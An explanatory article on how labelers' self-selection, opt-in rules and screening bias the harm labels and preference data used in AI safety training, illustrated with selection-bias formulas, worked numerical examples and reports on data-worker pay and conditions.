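# Self-selection of labelers and its effects on safety training data

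## How harmful-content data is made and by whom

Developers of AI systems pay people to write harmful prompts and to judge which texts, images and model replies are harmful. This work produces safety training data, the examples from which a chatbot learns what to refuse and a filter learns what to block. The people who do it are labelers (papers also call them annotators or raters), and those whose prompts or judgments end up in a dataset form its labeler pool. Labelers shape the pool by taking, skipping or leaving the work (self-selection), and the data collector shapes it by deciding who may work and whose labels to keep (screening).

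A pool of labelers stands in for a larger target population, such as everyone in a country who uses a given chatbot. If people willing to read threats and abuse for pay also judge such text differently from the rest of that population, the pool's average judgment will differ from the population's. Survey researchers call this gap selection bias and have long dealt with it in polls that people can decline to answer.

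### Prompts, labels and their uses

To make a harm label, a labeler reads a passage, checks it against written guidelines and marks it harmful or harmless. The labeler sometimes adds a category, such as hate speech, or a severity grade. A labeler's flag rate is the share of items they mark harmful.

Labels like these train content classifiers, programs that estimate the probability that a text is harmful. A developer can use a classifier to block harmful prompts to a chatbot, block its harmful replies, or clean the text on which it trains. The best-known case is ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, revealed that workers in Kenya had read such text for OpenAI. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they went through tens of thousands of passages, including hate speech and detailed descriptions of murder and rape, so that the system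 could detect such language and filter it out.

Labelers also compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, a preference model learns to score any reply. In the usual set-up, the chance that a labeler prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%; if A leads by one point, it is about 73%. The preference model then scores new replies in bulk, and training pushes the chatbot toward replies that score well. A fairly small group's sense of what is acceptable can therefore influence far more replies than the group ever rated. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors at OpenAI read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of replies.

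Harmful prompts come largely from red teaming, trying to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can find and fix the failure. This can be a frustrating way to earn money. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a former worker for the platform Outlier describes two-hour slots of "adversarial probing" in which anyone who had not made the model fail by the end was paid nothing.

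A prompt that succeeds can be paired with a better reply and used as a training example. It can also go into a safety evaluation, a fixed set of prompts that testers give a model to count its harmful replies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports on one with 1,849 prompts. It recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's reply, because a model that refuses a legitimate request has also failed. Somebody's view of harm therefore affects the choice of prompts, the score for each request and the score for each reply.

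### Seven places to drop out

Take an imagined worker, Dana, a technical writer in Ohio who has just lost a job and sees an advertisement for AI training work.

Dana decides whether to join, but her need for money strongly influences the decision. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes a real person in a similar position, Katya, a content marketer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. She first came across the data company Mercor through a web page that asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still unemployed and needing a new place to live, she went back and did the interview. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that 83% of the platform workers who answered gave financial necessity as their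 main motive. People with other options are presumably scarcer in the labeler pool from the start.

The collector then decides who is eligible. Dana lives in the United States, which helps a good deal. On December 5, 2026, only 18% of the 4,968 open roles counted by the job board AITraining.jobs in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* were open worldwide. Workers can also lose eligibility suddenly. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, has documented that the platform Remotasks shut thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024.

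Under an opt-in rule, harmful content is supposed to go only to workers who have agreed to see it. But in a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 11% of workers said they would lose the job if they refused to sign the consent form. Others are never given the choice. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) concerns moderators who spent years viewing the worst content on social media without being told that their work was being used to train AI.

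Many projects also set an entry test. The collector writes and grades it, but Dana has to decide whether to take it. In the American survey, 53% of respondents said they aren't paid for time spent on qualifying tests, so someone with two children and a second job may reasonably decline.

If Dana gets in, whether she continues is only partly up to her. Some labelers quit after starting (attrition), sometimes because of what they have seen. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and eventually quit. But collectors also end many of these jobs. Katya's first project stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor cancelled it within days. GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies Google with raters, fired almost 250 people in September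 2025 after several had complained about pay discrepancies (Casilli, *New Report by AFP*).

Instead of quitting, a labeler can skip a single item. More than sixty percent of the American respondents said they at least occasionally skip or escalate tasks because the time limit is too short. A collector can take this choice away too. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on its Gemini chatbot that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise and should rate whatever part they understood.

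The collector alone controls quality checks. A common method is to slip in items with a known answer and count how often the labeler agrees with it. This catches carelessness and cheating. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. The method can also penalize labelers for their opinions. If Dana keeps labeling items as threats when the answer key lists them as jokes, her score falls just as it would if she were clicking at random. Suspension, for whatever reason, is common. In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended.

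Even a labeler who remains after all this may have no effect on the final data, because several people usually judge each item and the collector has to combine their labels into one. The simplest method of aggregation is a majority vote. If Dana and one other person mark a message harmful and three people do not, the dataset records "harmless" and omits both objections. Some collectors have labelers discuss their disagreements instead. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal in which a Google rater describes "consensus meetings" between people who disagreed. In the rater's experience, the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing the answer.

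The first six hurdles together determine Dana's participation probability, the chance that she ends up in the pool. This is her chance of joining, times her chance of being eligible if she joins, and so on, so modest differences compound. Say Dana has an 80% chance of accepting sensitive work and a 75% chance of staying, while her neighbor Ruth, alike in every other respect, has 20% and 50%. Dana is then six times as likely to be in the pool (0.60 against 0.10). This biases the labels only if Dana and Ruth also judge harm differently.

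### Who does the work in 2025 and 2026

There is no census of this workforce. AWU-CWA and TechEquity guess that tens of thousands of people are behind the large models, but say the public data are too thin to establish the number. Cox reports that OpenAI alone has "thousands and thousands" of contractors, and Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. *GENDIS* (2026), a research dataset of YouTube comments on gender, had only nine labelers, three each for India, Kenya and Nigeria, so one resignation would have removed a third of a country's labelers.

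The oldest arrangement is the open platform, where workers look for small tasks and are paid for each one. Venezuelans became some of its most important workers during their country's economic collapse, the scholar Julián Posada tells Hendrix in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026). Vendors such as GlobalLogic, Telus and Sama work more like ordinary employers. They assign people to a project, give them a queue of tasks and often time each one. There is also a newer market for specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 that recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists at rates that can exceed $150 an hour.

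Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Most labeled data, half also moderated content, and 51 said they had at some point worked directly for OpenAI. Two thirds (89) reported exposure to graphic material, 60 of them daily. Those with more exposure did not earn more, so higher pay does not seem to draw people to the most graphic work. Men reported moderation work and graphic exposure more often than women did, so the people who see harmful items are not a cross-section even of one country's data workers.

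| Group | Pay | Make-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform workers, Egypt | about $1.22 an hour | 76% men; 74% aged 18 to 34 | Raymond and colleagues |
| Data workers, Kenya | most often $200 to $300 a month | 77 men, 57 women; mostly aged 20 to 40 | Wilson and colleagues |
| Data workers, United States | median $15 an hour | 52% women; 80% White; 34% with a disability | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
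| Google raters at GlobalLogic, mostly in the United States | from $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters" | at first mostly teachers; also writers and people with doctorates | Casilli |
| Roles advertised online, many for specialists | median $50 an hour advertised | varies by role | AITraining.jobs |

These figures call for some caution because several come from self-selected samples. The Kenyan researchers recruited through a messaging channel that workers had joined voluntarily, and the American survey went out over social media and worker networks, where people with a grievance may be more likely to answer. Advertised rates also don't show what workers actually earn. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the worst. Still, none of these groups looks much like the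 general public of its country, let alone the users of a chatbot with a worldwide audience. The same was true of earlier pools. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts that 68% of the American workers who supplied Anthropic's preference data in 2022 were White, and more than 70% had a university degree.

### Do those who remain see less harm?

Labelers who remain may hold a narrower view of harm than those who dropped out, meaning that they would flag fewer of the same items. Such a difference matters more for safety data than differences in age, sex or schooling, but it is harder to observe.

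Labelers who can choose their tasks might judge harm differently from the public. "I refuse tasks that contradict my morals," one Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues. Each such refusal removes a person with firm views from the pool for the very items where those views would matter. Other workers seek out sensitive tasks. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of always signing up for them because of a past job as a victims' advocate, and may well notice more harm than the average reader. These anecdotes don't show which type is more common, and a pool with many of both could, on average, judge harm much as the public does.

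The effect of self-selection on the labels also depends on how much the guidelines leave to labelers' judgment. According to the investigation that Casilli reproduces, Google's raters received a document in April 2025 that counts a slur as a violation if the model introduces it, but not if the model repeats it after the user. (Google says that its policies on hate speech have not changed.) When a rule like this decides an item, Dana and Ruth should give the same label whatever they privately think, so it hardly matters which of them stayed. When the rule doesn't cover an item, such as a veiled threat or a joke about a minority, the label depends on the judgment of whoever is still in the job.

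## When a self-selected pool gives biased labels

Dana, the imagined technical writer, is six times as likely as her neighbor Ruth to end up in the labeler pool. If Ruth would flag more messages than Dana, the pool's average flag rate will be too low, and survey statisticians have a short formula for calculating the error.

### The size of the bias

Each member of the target population has a participation probability, p, and a flag rate, y, which is the share of a fixed set of messages that they would flag. People who never see the messages also have a flag rate, but no one observes it.

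The population's average judgment is the plain mean of y. In the pool's average, people count in proportion to their chance of being there, so someone with p = 0.6 counts three times as much as someone with p = 0.2. The pool's average is therefore about

mean of (p × y) ÷ mean of p

How far this lies from the mean of y depends on the covariance of p and y, which is the mean of (p × y) minus the product of the two separate means. The covariance is positive if people who flag a lot are also likelier to take part, and negative if they are less likely to. Substituting it into the expression above leaves the mean of y plus one extra term, and that term is the selection bias:

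selection bias ≈ Cov(p, y) ÷ mean of p

*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives this formula for online surveys that anyone can choose to fill in. The formula is approximate because who responds varies by chance, but this variation has little effect in a large pool.

The formula needs one adjustment for labeling. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that a survey ends when the questions run out, but labelers often continue until they choose to stop. If every label counts equally in the dataset, someone who labels a thousand messages has a hundred times the influence of someone who stops after ten. In that case, p should be the number of labels a person is likely to contribute, not just their chance of joining.

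Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. Half are strict and flag 60% of the messages, and the other half are lenient and flag 20%. The town's average flag rate is 40%. Strict people take part with probability 0.2 and lenient people with probability 0.6, so the pool has about 100 strict labelers and 300 lenient ones. The pool's average is (100 × 60% + 300 × 20%) ÷ 400, or 30%.

The formula gives the same answer. The mean of (p × y) is 0.12, and the means of p and y are both 0.4, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04. Dividing by 0.4 gives a bias of −0.10, so the pool's estimate is ten percentage points too low. If the two groups swap participation rates, the pool flags 50%, which is ten points too high.

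| Strict people who take part | Lenient people who take part | Overall participation | Pool's flag rate (town: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| 1% | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | 37.5% |

Every labeler in this town is careful and reports exactly what they think, so a quality check for random clicking would not flag any of these pools.

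### Why participation and judgment might go together

Eckman and her co-authors use a health insurance survey to illustrate the problem. Researchers who hand out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms will overestimate how many people have insurance, because insured people are more likely to be there.

In 2006, the survey methodologist Robert Groves described several ways participation and answers could be related. They may have separate causes. For example, p might depend on whether someone has free afternoons, and y on how their parents talked at dinner. If those causes are unrelated, the covariance is zero. Alternatively, one trait may affect both participation and answers, or the thing the survey measures may itself affect whether people take part.

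Eckman and colleagues apply the common-cause case to labeling with the example of a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. The cyclist is more likely than most people to accept a job labeling photographs of possible bike-lane violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others see none, so the labels will contain too many violations.

With harmful text, the common cause could work in either direction. People who aren't bothered by insults may be more willing to take the work and may also flag fewer insults, which would make the covariance negative. The former victims' advocate seems more like the cyclist, and the formula depends only on the balance between these two kinds of labeler.

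Eckman and her co-authors expect participation and judgment to be correlated for many labeling tasks. This is reasonable, but their evidence comes from two separate sets of studies. Some studies find that labelers differ from the public. For example, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an open platform for small tasks, are younger and poorer than Americans in general and less likely to live in the South. Other studies find that certain traits affect labels. For instance, age and education influence whether people see a Wikipedia comment as an attack. For the labels to be biased, the traits that bring people into the pool must affect their judgment or be correlated with traits that do. The effects of different traits can also cancel out. If a pool's youth raised its flag rate by five points and its higher tolerance for insults lowered it by five, the average would be right.

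The bias also depends on the kind of message. The covariance is the correlation between p and y multiplied by their standard deviations. When a written rule settles how to label a message, the standard deviation of y is close to zero, and so is the bias.

Self-selection can bias labels even when a message has one correct label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as the item's true label plus three kinds of error, which come from the item's difficulty, the labeler's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. In one of its illustrations, two people each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge is right both times, and the other is wrong both times. Similarly, a pool in which few people recognize a code word for an ethnic group could keep mislabeling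 messages that use it. Tiredness is less worrying because its effects tend to average out, unless it affects everyone in the same direction.

A second version of Chew and colleagues' model lets the true label differ from person to person. This version better suits a joke about a minority, where the strict and the lenient labelers may both be reporting accurately. The developer then has to decide whose reports the dataset should reflect.

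### Low acceptance, unusual pools and large datasets

A pool's bias depends on whether strict and lenient people turn the work down at different rates, not on how many people turn it down overall. In the table above, two pools have the same participation rate of 2%, but one is exactly right and the other is off by ten points.

Real surveys show the same pattern. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a comparison by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, between its usual five-day survey, which 25% of people answered, and a slower, more thorough one, which 50% answered. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures and differed by four to eight points on the other seven. But in Belgium, a health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the census, which 96.5% of people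 answered. When Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 such studies in 2008, they found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias.

Raising the participation rate can make the labels more biased. Suppose the data collector in the imagined town offers a bonus that appeals only to lenient people, and lenient people's participation rises from 60% to 80%. Overall participation rises from 40% to 50%, but the pool's flag rate drops from 30% to 28%, further from the town's true rate.

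Low participation does allow a larger bias. Bethlehem shows that the bias can be at most the standard deviation of y times √(1/mean of p − 1). For a survey that 70% of people answer, this is 0.65 standard deviations. For 21minuten.nl, a Dutch web survey which about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in, it is 8.61. For a flag rate, which must be between 0% and 100%, a limit that high rules out nothing. So if nearly everyone declines a developer's job offer, that isn't evidence that the labels are biased, but the bound can't rule out a large bias.

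An unusual pool of labelers is also weak evidence of biased labels. According to Eckman and her co-authors, 22% of the labelers who helped train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, were Filipino and another 22% were Bangladeshi. No country's chatbot users have that mix of nationalities. Yet the labels are biased only if these labelers judged the replies differently, on average, from the people they stood in for. They might do so for a joke about religion but not for instructions for making a bomb. Calling a pool representative or unrepresentative therefore makes little sense without saying what its members are labeling.

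What about simply collecting more labels? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, has an exact equation for the error of any sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, f is the share of the population in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but self-selection doesn't, and in a large population even a tiny ρ can cause a large error.

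Meng estimates from a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election that the correlation ρ between reporting a choice and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, so Trump voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. If the correlation were 0.05, still small by most standards, answers from half of all eligible voters would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

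A larger sample does help if it includes nearly everyone. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a sample of 99% of the population gives almost no error even if its selection is somewhat biased. No labeling project comes close to that, because a few hundred or a few thousand people judge messages on behalf of millions. When f is that close to zero, ρ/√f governs the error, and hiring twice as many people through the same advertisement leaves f close to zero and ρ/√f roughly unchanged.

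In the imagined town, the pool flags 30% when the right answer is 40%. With one label each from 400 labelers, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points. With 40,000 labelers in a much bigger town with the same habits, it would be less than half a point. Both intervals miss 40%, and the second looks far more convincing. However many labels this pool produces, their average is no more accurate than the average of about 24 labels from people picked at random. Reducing random noise is a good reason to buy more labels, but the collector has to recruit differently to include the missing strict people.

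### When the records look fine

Suppose that all the strict people in the town are over fifty and all the lenient people are under fifty. The collector asks labelers their age and finds 100 older people and 300 younger ones, though the town has equal numbers of each. The collector can see the imbalance and correct for it by counting each older labeler three times, which brings the average back to 40%.

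Suppose instead that each age group is half strict and half lenient. The pool then contains 200 older labelers and 200 younger ones, which matches the census, and each group flags 30%. The pool's flag rate is still ten points off, but the collector can't use the records to correct it because the age mix is already right.

Weighting can correct some self-selection bias in surveys, but not all of it. The National Research Council describes an American survey on adult education that women were more likely to answer than men. Weighting by sex solved the problem. In surveys about volunteering, however, volunteers respond at higher rates than non-volunteers even within each demographic group, so standard adjustments can't remove the resulting bias. Volunteers are presumably also more willing to help a researcher, and there is no census data on that willingness to use for weighting.

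Data are "missing at random" if, among people with the same recorded traits, those who take part and those who don't would give the same answers on average. (The name is confusing because participation may be far from random overall.) If their answers would still differ, the data are "missing not at random". Labelers' tolerance for abuse is a worrying possible cause of this second kind, because it could affect both p and y, and a collector who asks only about age, sex and country would never see it.

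Adjusting a self-selected pool for a few recorded traits may not remove its bias, as polling for the Dutch election of 2006 shows. Bethlehem compares three polls from panels that people had chosen to join with a study that drew its respondents at random from the population register. All three polls had adjusted for imbalances in their panels, yet they missed the result by an average of 1.3 to 2 seats per party, and one gave the Socialist Party 32 seats when it won 25. The random study missed by an average of 0.36. Its face-to-face interviews may explain part of the difference, but sample size probably doesn't, because its sample was hardly bigger than that of the largest poll.

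In the most extreme cases, people take part because of the judgment they plan to give. More than 90,000 people voted online for the Dutch Book of the Year in 2005, and 72% chose a new translation of the Bible that wasn't among the nominees. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper had campaigned for it. Users who rate chatbot replies behave a little like these voters. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that they mostly press a button when something delights them or, more often, when something goes wrong. It cites one deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% based on raw feedback and 83% after correction.

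Paid labelers can also self-select if they're allowed to skip items, because they read each message before deciding whether to label it. Suppose ten labelers read a message, and six think it's a threat while four don't. If three of the six skip it because they find it too unpleasant, three people flag the message and four don't. A majority vote then records the message as harmless, even though most of the people who read it thought it was a threat.

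A developer can't tell from the pool alone how biased its labels are. As Meng explains, a sample contains only people who took part, so it holds no direct information about how they differ from those who didn't. Pollsters can later compare their samples with election results, but labels for harmful content have no equivalent check, so a developer who wants to know what the absent people think has to ask some of them.

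### Is labeling enough like a survey?

A machine-learning engineer might object that a developer wants a model that gives sensible answers to new messages, not an estimate of the percentage of Americans who would flag a particular message. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), the slides of a course for survey researchers, makes a similar distinction. Surveys aim at unbiased estimates, while machine learning aims at performance on new cases and may deliberately oversample rare groups. Most messages get only about three labels, too few for a representative panel on each message. According to the slides, machine-learning researchers typically don't correct for unrepresentative labelers.

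Some uses of labels are effectively surveys, though. When labelers judge a model's replies in a safety evaluation, the main result is the share they found harmful, which is an average of people's judgments. The pool from the imagined town would judge 30% of a model's replies harmful, when the town as a whole would judge 40% harmful.

Training is similar, though less obviously. A classifier trained on these labels learns to estimate how likely a message of a given kind is to be labeled "harmful", and it can only learn this for the pool that did the labeling. This is true even with only three labels per message. Chance will make some messages look too harmful and others too harmless, but these errors largely cancel over thousands of messages. If lenient people are overrepresented throughout, the errors consistently lean toward "harmless", and the classifier learns them as a pattern. Eckman,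 Plank and Kreuter similarly say that the labels on any one item need not mirror the population, but that its views should be represented across many items.

A better reply for the engineer is that if the pool flags every kind of message ten points too rarely, it still ranks the messages correctly from least to most harmful. A developer who needs only the ranking can lower the cut-off for blocking and lose nothing. Survey research offers some support for this. The National Research Council reports that a survey can get the relationship between two variables right even when it gets their averages badly wrong, though it describes the question as understudied.

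This works only if the bias is about the same for every kind of message, and there is little reason to expect that given the common causes of bias. The cyclist's labels are skewed only on bike lanes. People who shrug off insults may be as alarmed as anyone by instructions for a poison. Their labels would then rate insults too low relative to poisons, and no single cut-off can correct the order. If the developer also uses labels from the same pool to choose the cut-off, the bias returns.

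Preference models depend even more directly on who is in the pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a standard preference model ranks each reply by its average chance of beating the others across everyone who supplied the data. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Training therefore amounts to a vote among only the people in the pool.

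Suppose strict people in the town always prefer a refusal to a risky question and lenient people always prefer a full answer. The town is evenly split, so a preference model trained on everyone would give the two replies equal scores. In the self-selected pool, the full answer wins 75% of the comparisons, so a model trained on the pool scores it about 1.1 points higher than the refusal. Training the chatbot with that model then pushes it toward answering.

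Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer replies that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The feedback records which reply each person preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them.

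The engineer is right about some tasks. According to the course slides, expertise matters more than representativeness on specialist tasks. A chemist can check whether a recipe for nerve gas would work without consulting a cross-section of the public. But a chemist has no special authority on whether the chatbot should repeat a crude joke about someone's religion.

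## Opt-in rules, warnings and who accepts the work

An opt-in rule protects labelers from content they don't want to see. It also makes participation depend on how people feel about that content, and those feelings may affect what they call harmful. If they do, the rule makes participation covary with judgment, which biases the pool. The size of the effect depends on what labelers know when they choose and what they lose by refusing.

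### What labelers agree to

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a filter for sexual, hateful and violent text, among other categories. OpenAI's vendors chose labelers for their skill and their willingness to do such difficult work. Counselors vetted the labelers before they opted in, and anyone could opt out later. Someone with a history of abuse might therefore decline, or a counselor might screen them out first. OpenAI also wrote detailed guidelines and held regular sessions on borderline cases to leave little room for personal judgment, which should limit the effect of losing such people.

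Refusing was easier at DeepMind. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had contractors on Google's internal labeling platform judge whether machine-written text was toxic. The contractors were paid for their time rather than per item. They could split that time between this task and others without toxic content, or refuse the toxic task altogether, and some did refuse. Both accounts are several years old, and either company may do things differently now.

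Prolific is a platform where researchers and AI developers recruit people for paid online studies. Under its current rules, set out in *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?*, researchers should show such a study only to members who have said they are "willing to participate in studies which may contain harmful, graphic or upsetting content". They must also attach a warning, and Prolific expects it to include keywords that name the material, such as "animal abuse". Members see this warning before they decide whether to take part, and read a fuller one in the consent form. According to Prolific's *Sensitive or disturbing study content*, members who reserve a place and then change their minds can return the study without harm to their account. If a study uses generative AI, whose output nobody fully controls, members must also be able to skip any task without penalty.

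The general question about upsetting material doesn't mention sexual content, so Prolific cautions researchers that people may not have had it in mind when they answered. Someone who said yes while thinking of car crashes may still turn down a study with the keywords "sexually explicit images". People in a particular pool have therefore made two decisions, one about upsetting material in general and one about the study's topic.

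For tasks with adult content, Amazon Mechanical Turk required a standard warning in the title and let only workers with an "Adult Content Qualification" take them. Workers got the qualification by agreeing to do such tasks. AWS's *Selecting eligible workers* defines it more broadly, as being over 18 and willing to work on potentially offensive content, so workers couldn't use it to accept nudity but refuse racial slurs. Amazon has announced that the platform will close permanently on September 30, 2026, so the rule now matters mainly to people who use its older labels.

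### Filters and the size of the pool

Task designers, the people who write and post the tasks, often worry that rules like these will leave them short of workers. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual sessions of about an hour with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 platform representatives to discuss mock-ups of warnings and filters. One designer expected most workers to hide sensitive tasks if they could, and feared that studies would then not find enough workers. Another pointed out that a broad "sensitive" label would make workers miss some tasks they wouldn't have minded. Three workers preferred to judge each task by its warning, because a filter might leave them with less to do, while another put mental health ahead of the number of tasks available.

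Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 task designers, 16 of them in industry. Two said that extensive screening or disclosure could shrink the pool and put their projects at risk. Others cared more about who would be missing. One left Prolific's sensitivity filters off because the task needed workers who were sensitive to the content "to a particular extent". Another did no pre-screening, so as not to lose marginalized people. These designers were giving up some protection for workers in exchange for a less skewed pool. (Prolific's current checklist tells researchers to use the filter in every such study. It says that Prolific may pause a study without a warning, but doesn't mention a penalty for leaving the filter off.)

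A rule that turns away fewer people can still skew the labels more. Suppose a platform has 1,000 workers, 100 of whom have experienced racist abuse. Those 100 would flag 70% of a set of messages about race and the other 900 would flag 40%, for an average of 43%. If the platform offers a broad filter for sensitive content, 50 of the 100 use it, as do 270 of the others, who dislike gore or swearing. If the task instead carries a specific warning about racist abuse, 80 of the 100 stay away, but only 90 of the others do.

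| Rule | Workers who decline | Pool's flag rate (all workers: 43%) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 320 | 42.2% |
| Specific warning | 170 | 40.7% |

The specific warning turns away about half as many workers and produces nearly three times the bias. It is also better for the workers, because they can avoid the one topic that hurts them and still take everything else. Protecting labelers well therefore partly conflicts with keeping the pool balanced. Even if all 100 stayed away, though, the average would drop only to 40%. Losing a small group can't move an average far, but it may remove most of the people who would recognize a particular insult.

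A platform representative who spoke to Qian and colleagues described reserving self-harm tasks for an "expert" group, reasoning that someone who works in counter-terrorism, for example, is better prepared for disturbing material. This is hard to reconcile with the diverse sample that several task designers wanted. Reserving tasks for experts would spare some vulnerable people, and experts may catch coded references to suicide that others miss. But being able to cope with disturbing material doesn't make someone's view typical on questions such as whether a dark joke about self-harm is acceptable.

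Warnings may also change the answers of the people who stay. Some of the designers Qian and colleagues interviewed kept their warnings vague for this reason. One, who had workers label bias in job advertisements, wanted to tell them enough to make an informed choice without shaping their answers. If a collector adds a warning and the flag rate goes up, it is therefore hard to tell whether lenient people left or everyone is looking harder for harm.

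### Three predictions about who says yes

Three predictions about opt-in rules seem reasonable, though they can't all be true of the same job. People who are hurt by harmful content may stay away, so the labels miss some harm. People who care about the issue may volunteer, so the labels mark too much content as harmful. Or most people may need the money and accept any task they are offered, so an opt-in rule hardly changes who does the labeling.

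The obvious test is to compare the judgments of labelers who agreed to label harmful content with those of labelers who declined. None of the studies discussed here did this, so the evidence is indirect. The comparison would be awkward because people who decline leave no labels. They would need to judge something else, perhaps milder messages or neutral descriptions of the worst ones. They often don't explain why they declined, either. One designer told Qian and colleagues that the feedback form on their platform appeared only at the end of a task, so workers who left early never saw it. Another had adapted a survey tool to show a form when someone tried to leave.

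### Staying away from what hurts

Workers describe avoiding some kinds of content. In sessions that Qian and colleagues ran, one worker said they never wanted a task involving sexual exploitation, and another had never liked seeing violence. But an opt-in question can't screen out workers who don't yet know that the content will hurt them. The worker who ruled out sexual exploitation discovered a second limit only by doing a task that showed a violent fight.

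Experiments with ordinary internet users suggest that warnings turn away fewer people than task designers fear. Instagram blurs some distressing pictures behind a warning screen that users can remove. *A nervous wait* (2023) found in three experiments that these screens made people anxious beforehand without softening their reaction to the pictures. It also cites earlier research suggesting that people typically choose to look. *For Whom The Trigger Warns*, an outline of a similar experiment, cites work by Bridgland and colleagues in which warnings did not significantly affect whether people avoided the material.

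These findings apply only partly to labeling. An Instagram user decides whether to look at one picture, perhaps out of curiosity, while a labeler decides whether to spend hours on such material for money. The hours should make labelers more reluctant and the money should make them less reluctant, but the experiments measure neither effect.

The experiments also concern how many people look, but bias depends on who those people are. *For Whom The Trigger Warns* includes the hypothesis that people with more morbid curiosity will uncover more pictures. If so, even a warning that few people heed could leave a slightly unusual group of viewers. But morbidly curious people could easily flag at least as much as other people do.

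This problem is better known in research on sexuality, where volunteers tend to report more sexual experience and more permissive attitudes than people who decline. If the same were true of labelers, a pool that had opted in to sexual content would probably flag too little of it. But answering questions about one's own life is uncomfortable in a different way from reading other people's messages, and permissive attitudes to sex don't imply a tolerance for threats or racist abuse. It is also hard to guess whether trauma makes people more or less likely to opt in, since one survivor of violence may avoid every reminder of it while another takes the work hoping to protect other people.

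The best data on paid labelers come from DeepMind, where Welbl and colleagues repeatedly asked contractors how the toxic task affected their well-being compared with similar work without negative language. Going by each person's most negative answer, 30% said it affected them much more, 32% a bit more, and 11% less. So although the contractors were free to refuse the task, many who accepted it still minded the content.

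This counts against a strong version of the prediction, in which only people who aren't easily upset remain, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. New contractors first got the question after 100 labels, so the survey missed anyone who had refused at the start or quit early, and those people may have been even more distressed. Distress is also an imperfect predictor of how someone labels. A contractor can find a message horrible to read and still decide that it doesn't meet the definition of toxic.

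### Volunteers with a cause

People who care about a subject sometimes seek out the work, like the former victims' advocate who always signed up for Google's sensitive tasks. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer case in *AUTALIC*. They collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit and recruited nine undergraduate volunteers to mark which ones were ableist (devalued disabled people). Some volunteered because they cared deeply about the subject, and at least three described themselves as neurodivergent (having autism or another difference in how their minds work).

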